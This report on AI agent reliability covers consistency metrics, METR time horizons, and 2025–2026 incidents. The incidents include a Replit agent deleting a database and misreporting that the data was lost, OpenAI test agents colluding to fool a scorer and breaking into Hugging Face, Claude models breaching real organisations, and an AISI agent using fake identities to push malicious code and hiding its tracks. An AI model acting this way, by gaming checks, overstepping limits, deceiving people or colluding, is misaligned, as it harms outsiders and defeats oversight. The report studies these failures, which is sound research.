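- Trajectory consistency is whether the agent takes the same kinds of action in similar proportions and, as a separate score, whether it takes them in the same order.
- Resource consistency is whether its attempts cost similar amounts of time, money and computation.

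The agents' methods varied as well as their results. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt, but in different orders. For example, an airline agent might check the customer's identity before looking up the booking on one attempt, and after looking it up on another. The refund would be the same, but an auditor would accept only the first order. Costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

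Consistency has improved less than accuracy. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while the overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. That score combines consistency with how well agents cope with changed conditions and predict their own success. The newer models predicted their success better, but their consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they know more ways to do a task.

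The formula for outcome consistency may explain part of this, because it gives consistent failure the same score as consistent success. If a model improves from solving a hard task one time in ten to solving it half the time, its score falls from 0.64 to zero. Some small models may therefore score high mainly because they consistently fail. Using only five attempts also distorts the scores. An agent that succeeds half the time should score zero, but would average 0.2 over five attempts because its successes and failures won't split evenly.

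Wording also affected how well the agents worked. They coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, but some models did much worse when their instructions were reworded without a change in meaning. The newest models were only modestly better at handling reworded instructions.

### How long a task agents can finish

Agents have nevertheless become much better at long tasks. METR, a research organisation, measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person. Its researchers time people on software tasks, then run each model about eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. They fit a curve to the results that gives the model's chance of success at any task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success.

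METR introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for frontier models such as OpenAI's o3. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026.

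The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50 percent threshold doesn't measure reliable performance, and that nobody has data for 95 or 99 percent.

METR publishes time horizons at an 80 percent success rate as well as at 50 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon is a few hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at four.

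If every extra hour of work carried the same risk of a mistake that ruins the task, a model's 80 percent horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time) would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). For Opus 4.5, it was about a tenth. Length therefore can't be the only reason the model fails, and it must also fail at some fairly short tasks for other reasons.

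The 80 percent horizon is shorter than the 50 percent horizon, but it isn't clearly growing more slowly. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, it grew about ninefold on these figures, while the 50 percent horizon grew at least threefold. The comparison is rough, because METR changed its tasks in between and has only a lower limit for Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon. Witkin, who criticizes the whole method in *Against the METR graph*, also notes that the two horizons have improved at similar rates.

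These figures don't measure consistency between runs, because an agent can reach an 80 percent success rate either by always failing the same fifth of the tasks or by failing each task about a fifth of the time. METR runs each task several times, so its data could help distinguish these cases.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because the best models solve nearly all of its current tasks. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

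METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, the agent doesn't deal with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and a single mistake rarely ruins a task. The last difference matters most for safety, since agents often can't undo their mistakes in real work.

Figures from inside AI companies are much lower. According to Naam, models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The companies' own experts may work faster than the programmers METR timed, perhaps ten times faster, which would explain part of the difference. Naam cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models now available, but it was extrapolated from a general index of capability, not measured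 by METR.

### Do the three improve together?

Nobody has yet measured the consistency of beliefs, preferences and work in the same models over several generations, and the separate studies don't show a common trend. In Potash's test, Claude Opus 5.5 was more coherent than the smaller Haiku 5.5. Preference coherence rose with model size in one study but not in another. Agents can finish much longer tasks than they could two years ago, but they are only slightly more consistent when they repeat a task.

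Even two tests of the same kind of consistency can give different results. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of GPT-5.4 Mini's choices, but the model passed Ajayi and colleagues' test only 54 percent of the time without reasoning and 74 percent with it. Someone could therefore make models look coherent or incoherent by choosing the test.

A model's beliefs, preferences and work might not be equally consistent. An agent can work consistently even if its own preferences are incoherent, because a customer's instructions give it its goal. An agent with perfectly coherent preferences may still vary its work because several methods seem equally good, or because it makes mistakes.

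Researchers could test whether coherence in beliefs, preferences and work is correlated by giving all the tests to several generations of models from the same developers. As with error-incoherence, they would have to choose work tasks on which all the models succeed equally often. They would also have to control for general ability, since a more capable model may do better on every test for unrelated reasons. It would be evidence of a link if, among equally able models, those with more coherent preferences also had more coherent beliefs and worked more consistently.

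A training experiment would provide stronger evidence. Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their measure as a training reward to make agents more coherent. If researchers did this and the agents' repeated attempts at unrelated work also became more alike, the two kinds of consistency would probably have a common cause. The researchers could then repeat Zhou and Ackerman's experiment on the retrained agents to see whether their more coherent preferences now affected how hard they worked.

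## Were the serious incidents of 2025 and 2026 random or goal-directed?

After a serious incident, investigators can often read an agent's record step by step and see what it was trying to do, whereas test scores show how often agents fail. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, most runs did nothing harmful. The runs that went wrong usually pursued a goal through many steps, and that goal was nearly always to complete or pass a test.

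### Deleted databases and cloud outages

Some earlier incidents looked more like accidents. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would keep test and live databases separate. In December 2025, one of Amazon's cloud services was interrupted. The press linked the interruption to Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, but Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than AI.

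Both companies explained what allowed their agents to do damage, but not why the agents did it. Each case was also a single run. If a thousand copies of Replit's agent had been given the same database and instructions, perhaps one would have deleted the database, or perhaps nearly all of them would have. Nothing suggests that either agent wanted to cause harm, but without repeated runs nobody can say whether the error was mostly variance or mostly bias.

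### How a test became an attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

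For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of these runs, including the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

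The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it was supposed to use could not lead to the flag. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, though OpenAI had not set up such a check.

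The agents therefore spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist. Some tried to fake the records of their own commands, while others tried to find out how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found working login details for Hugging Face. By the following afternoon, most of the agents using the board were attacking the company to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal more about the scorer. According to OpenAI, they reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

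The agents acted on a belief they had never checked, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in its shortest vending run, and broke into a real company.

### What the agents were after

METR's investigators used a language model to classify why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or the records of other runs, and 66 in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. An agent could have several reasons. The scorer was the main one for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30.

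OpenAI's account differs slightly, but the agents were reward hacking either way. OpenAI describes agents looking for the answers online. METR thinks the answers were less important, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

The counts are rough. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, made the classifications, and the investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives its behaviour. But the agents' actions fit the motive they gave, because most of their projects before the attack were attempts to fool the scorer.

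Many agents had a purpose but no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would serve it, and hoped to find something useful to share. One of the attack's main coordinators reasoned that old logs might contain new ideas and that it had plenty of budget left to look. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do.

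The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that its instructions did not cover attacking outside systems, but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Another decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, which it considered social engineering (manipulating people to get access). METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

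Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do this, although some of them believed they had already lost their chance of passing. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to the message board.

### One goal across many copies

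In this incident, hundreds of copies worked towards the same unwanted goal for several days. On the hot-mess view, a goal that an AI acquires by mistake should vary between copies and fade over time. The copies had the same training and similar tasks, and the message board let them keep a project going after the agent that started it had stopped.

For example, about ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same impossible task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The new agent divided the work among other agents, and while it was active it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some of the agents it recruited then recruited others. Even if a single run could not stay coherent over a long task, that would not have stopped the project, because another run could continue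 it.

The collective was also disorderly. Agents duplicated work, confidently predicted events that didn't happen and set off false alarms with their own equipment. One gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent. Yet METR judged that together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. In this respect they resembled the large company described earlier.

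This is good evidence that copies of a model can share an unwanted goal, but the goal here was only to get passing scores on a test that would end within days. METR found frequent attempts to fool automatic checks but only rare and weak signs that agents aimed to hide from people, though it could have missed clearer signs. So the incident doesn't show that any of these agents had a lasting goal beyond the test.

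### Chance or circumstances?

Whether the attack looks random depends on which runs an observer counts. METR doesn't say exactly how many agents OpenAI launched. If it was 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5 percent of the total. Scoring each run only as an attack or not would then give an error-incoherence of 96.5 percent, and the attack would look like a rare and erratic failure.

Of the 533 agents that were active on the board and had found it at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. If exactly 90 percent had joined, error-incoherence would be 10 percent, so nearly all of the error would be bias. The formula assumes separate attempts at one task, whereas these agents had different tasks and read one another's messages, so neither figure is a proper measurement. But they show how a model can seem erratic across all its runs and yet behave very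 predictably in one situation.

OpenAI identified difficult tasks as part of what put agents in that situation. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The difficult tasks led agents to search their surroundings for another way to pass, and some agents found the board.

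Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. Hägele and colleagues found that errors vary more between runs when models happen to reason for longer. In the ExploitGym runs, extra time instead gave more agents a chance to reach the same board and join the same project. An operator who didn't know about the board would have seen only that long runs sometimes went badly wrong.

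### What training and the test set-up contributed

OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating had increased during training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received the reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely. During one of its training runs, the research model also came to search more often for unintended ways into the surrounding computer system.

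This fits the part of bias that Hägele and colleagues call bias in the training objective. OpenAI wanted agents that could do the tasks, but it sometimes rewarded agents that only appeared to have done them. Hägele and colleagues predicted that capable AI will rarely pursue a misaligned goal consistently, but they made an exception for such cases, so the attack doesn't refute their prediction. It does suggest that the exception covers some of the most serious failures of current systems.

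The explanation comes from OpenAI, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Two trends rising together also don't prove that one caused the other. But OpenAI gave specific examples of rewarded cheating, which makes its explanation more convincing than a general suspicion about training.

The test set-up also affected how often the models attacked. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy. When it later ran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions from its products, the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. These experiments were preliminary, but a drop that large means the July attack rate is weak evidence of how often the same models would do this in ordinary use.

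### Breaches by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations when they were supposed to be attacking fictional ones. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment.

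Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Treating these six as failures and the rest as successes would give an error-incoherence of 99.996 percent. That figure is close to meaningless, because most of the runs presumably never had a real organisation within reach and so could not have failed in this way. Four of the six affected the same organisation, which suggests that similar circumstances led to similar conduct.

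At first, the models did the job they had been given, but on the wrong targets. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) noted that they differed in what they did once the evidence showed that the targets were real. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real but carried on, eventually reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded within an hour.

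A mistaken belief about the target can explain what the research model did, but not why Opus 4.7 continued. The comparison can't show how consistent either model is, because both the models and the situations were different. Anthropic would have to put each model in the same position many times to find out whether Opus 4.7 usually continues and the research model usually stops.

The incidents also bear on Sohl-Dickstein's expectation that incoherence would be obvious throughout development. The earliest of Anthropic's cases dated from April, but the company found them only in July, when it looked for such cases. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing. OpenAI had an earlier warning in late June, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity from an ExploitGym run. Its staff traced the activity to agents misusing an internal service but decided the run didn't need to stop.

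### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident during a test in late July 2026. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, which had to break into a simulated network. AISI allowed them to use the internet so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations.

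If each run counts as 1 when the agent stayed within bounds and 0 when it did not, the average score is 112/122, or about 0.918. The formula from the earlier section then gives

error = 10/122 ≈ 0.082

bias² = (10/122)² ≈ 0.007

variance ≈ 0.075

error-incoherence = 0.075 / 0.082 ≈ 92 percent.

By this measure, the agents' misconduct was almost entirely random. But in the worst case, as AISI describes it, the agent clearly pursued a goal. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

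The calculation uses only the number of bad runs, so ten agents that each deleted a few files for no reason would have produced the same figure.

The figure also combines results from different models. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI counted, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
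| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 97% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | undefined |
| All runs pooled | 122 | 10 | 92% |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs, and Sol in about one in 35. Calculating the variance separately for each model and then adding it up lowers its share of the total error from 92 percent to about 81. Part of what looked like randomness was therefore a difference between models. Dividing the runs further, for instance by which of the two simulated networks the agent attacked, might lower the share again.

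The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. AISI traced most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. The count of ten bad runs may therefore overstate how often agents began acting this way on their own.

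AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete their assigned task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or specified what they could use the internet for. OpenAI likewise described Sol's two actions as attempts to find a way into the simulated network and retrieve the flag. AISI could not yet tell when Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. That uncertainty affects how to judge its intentions, but not whether its actions served a purpose.

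Other AISI tests suggest that this combination is common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in AISI's hacking tests tried to cheat at least occasionally. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. AISI counts an action as cheating only if the agent takes it to achieve the task's goal, so the cheating was goal-directed by definition, though it appeared in only a minority of runs.

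An agent can therefore be inconsistent between runs and purposeful within one. Whether a run goes wrong may depend on the random choice of a token, an impossible task or a message from another agent. Once it does, the agent can use all its ability to continue on that course. It makes little difference to a person harmed by that run that most other copies of the agent would not have harmed them.

### Which incidents come to light

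The incidents people hear about are not a fair sample of AI failures. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such a list shows that this behaviour happens, but not how often, because nobody knows how many runs the cases came from.

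Publicly reported incidents probably overrepresent goal-directed failures. Breaking into a company usually takes many connected steps, so an agent that loses track of its aim halfway through will rarely do enough to make the news, and its operator will simply restart the run. A destructive accident such as Replit's requires much less coherence because it can happen in one step, but it may stay private if the company has a backup. AISI and Anthropic reduced this bias by going back through all the runs in their reviews, although they were looking for harmful actions against outsiders, not every kind of failure.

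The three large incidents of 2026 also came from hacking tests. The agents had instructions to attack something, and the testers had disabled safeguards that the public versions have. An agent that merges customer records has less reason to break into anything. But it may have access to real data from the start, so a single careless command could do damage without the persistence that the ExploitGym agents showed.

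Results from one test don't carry over reliably to another, even for the same model. OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. It also reports that Astra is much less likely than Sol to take destructive actions, such as losing data, in realistic workplace settings. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites independent tests in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of public software.

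To tell whether an incident was due to chance or to the circumstances, researchers would need to put the same model in the same situation many times and compare what it does. METR could not do this for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model that carried out most of it. METR wants independent investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.
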